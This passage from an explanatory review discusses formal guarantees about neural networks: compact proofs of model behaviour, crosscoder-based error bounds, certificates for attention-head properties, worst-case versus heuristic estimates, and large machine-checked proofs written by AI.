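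The explanation was more accurate for models whose score tables were closer to the simple form, and proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for those models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to test explanations. An accurate explanation should give a tight bound, and a simple one should give a short proof.

### Errors without a pattern

The score table is a product of four matrices: the embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embeddings again. Gross and colleagues multiplied these matrices before splitting the result, so the errors in each matrix had already combined and largely cancelled. When they split the matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of the remainders, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the resulting proof established nothing useful about accuracy.

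Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. Suppose a hundred errors of size 0.01 have random signs. Their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for a sum of 1. In a deep network, softmax and other nonlinear steps separate the matrices, so a verifier cannot multiply them together before bounding the errors. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up.

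Later work has extended the approach, but not to a whole language model. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn the operations of mathematical groups and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. Researchers still had to write a proof by hand for each model and task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a way to automate that step. A crosscoder is a second network that describes a model's activations in many layers with a single list of features. The proof compares the model's activations with the crosscoder's description, one layer at a time. If the error entering layer l is at most e, the error leaving it is at most

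Ke + t,

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant and t is the new error from predicting the next layer's activations from the features. This bound has the same weaknesses as the global sensitivity bounds described earlier: the factors K multiply from layer to layer, and dot-product attention has no finite K over all inputs.

A large part of t arises when several features affect the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest feature accounted for 30% of a neuron's total feature input on average. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80%, while the error in reconstructing activations rose by about 20%. The bounds are informative within a single feed-forward layer but too loose to establish anything about the full model.

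### Certifying what attention does

Zhang and colleagues ask for less than a proof about every input. They take an observation about one input and test whether it holds throughout a neighbourhood. Their method certifies three kinds of statement about an attention head:

- **Top-k stability.** The same k positions receive the largest weights throughout the set.
- **Evidence mass.** Chosen positions together receive at least a stated share of the attention.
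- **Entropy.** The quantity −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ stays within a stated range. It is zero when one position receives all the attention and largest when all positions share it equally.

As described earlier, polynomial zonotopes let them compare scores directly when k is 1. For the other two properties, they bound each weight and use the fact that the weights sum to one. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.2, 0.55] and [0.1, 0.3]. The intervals alone allow the second weight to exceed the first. But because the first is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.1, the second is at most 0.4 and therefore always smaller than the first.

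Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences that repeat a name and used them to apply the top-1 test to heads 1 and 10 in GPT-2's first layer. Wang and colleagues had classified both as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. On the unchanged sentences, head 10 behaved as expected in all 60 and head 1 in 36. At a perturbation radius of 0.0005, the method certified head 10 in all 60 sentences and head 1 in one. Head 10 still passed in 95% of sentences at 0.001, but in none at 0.002.

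The result for head 10 extends the original finding from single inputs to small neighbourhoods. The result for head 1 is less clear, because a failed certificate does not prove that the head's attention changes.

In later layers, where the results again rest on sampling, the share of most-attended positions that the method certified was:

| Model | Layer | Radius | Certified | Not broken by attack |
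|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3 | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

The published figures for evidence mass have a more serious problem. In GPT-2's first layer, at a radius of 0.005, the method certified 85.4% of cases, but the attack left only 44.8% unbroken. A sound method cannot certify a case that an attack has broken. Zhang and colleagues write that the attack disrupts evidence mass in cases their method certifies. The average certified entropy range was also narrower than the range observed under attack (0.229 compared with 0.269), although a valid range must contain every observed value. Unless the tests measured different things, some of these certificates are false. The first-layer top-1 results do not have this contradiction.

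The certificates may still help people choose which parts of a model to remove. In a two-layer model with 1,218 parameters, Zhang and colleagues removed the head whose attention was more stable, reasoning that the other head was responding to the input. The usual method removes the head with the smaller gradient. Across 20 trained models, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% with their method and 78.5% with the usual one. They describe this as a proof of concept and leave open whether it works in language models.

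### Worst cases or typical cases

Gross and colleagues present formally verified proofs as one route to safe and reliable AI, citing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The main argument for a worst-case proof is that it holds even when someone searches for a failure. If a model fails on one prompt in a billion, ordinary users may seldom enter that prompt, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

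The argument against insisting on such proofs is that they may be impossibly long or give useless bounds, even for a model that behaves well. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour. They cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, by Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), which proposes treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. For the hundred random errors, this gives an estimated total of about 0.1. The estimate rises if someone discovers that the errors tend to have the same sign.

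A heuristic estimate can be wrong in the very cases that matter for safety. Training changes all the weights together, so their errors may be related in ways nobody has noticed, and an attacker looks for inputs on which errors add up. Randomized smoothing can also be wrong, but its user can calculate and choose the chance of error, whereas a heuristic estimate offers no such guarantee.

Ordinary testing already gives a good estimate of average accuracy. If one of the models that finds the largest number made eight mistakes on 10,000 random inputs, its accuracy would be at least about 99.85% with 95% confidence. This bound is much closer to the true accuracy than the 95.3% from the proof that avoids brute force. Testing becomes impractical for rare failures. Showing with the same confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion random tests without a failure,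 and the result covers only inputs drawn the same way.

Heuristic estimates would be most useful for failures that are too rare to sample and that no one is deliberately searching for. They cannot replace a proof against an attacker. But a worst-case bound that allows every possible outcome offers no protection either, so proofs help only if their bounds are tight enough to rule out the failures that matter.

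### Long proofs written by AI

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing machine-checked proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's language model, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long.

Software proofs have reached a similar scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points for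 inputs below 64 MB, using a model of the processor and operating system. For those inputs, the program must exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who co-wrote the Anthropic report, also led the work on compact proofs, but success in verifying software does not solve the problem they found in that work. Programmers divide software into functions and loops with particular purposes, so a prover can establish a fact about one part and reuse it elsewhere. With learned weights, someone must first discover any such divisions. The code that runs a language model is ordinary software, so the same method could prove that it never crashes, but that proof would not cover the text the model writes.

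Using AI to write more proofs does not by itself tighten a loose bound. If a proof assumes that all the unexplained errors add up rather than cancel, an AI can write every step correctly and still end with a useless result. Checking every case instead would take about 10⁴⁷ runs for GPT-2's ten-token prompts alone. AI could help by finding structure that people have missed, or by writing the separate proofs that researchers now write by hand. It would still need to find a short explanation of why the errors cancel, if one exists.

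A proof must also establish the right property. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes specifying the property and modelling the system. "The program does not crash" is easy to specify, unlike most of what people want from a language model's replies.

For some tasks, a developer can verify a model's output instead of proving anything about its weights. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) studies language models that write code together with a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof whatever produced it, so the guarantee does not depend on how the model works. The guarantee applies to each finished program, and only to tasks whose correct result someone can specify.
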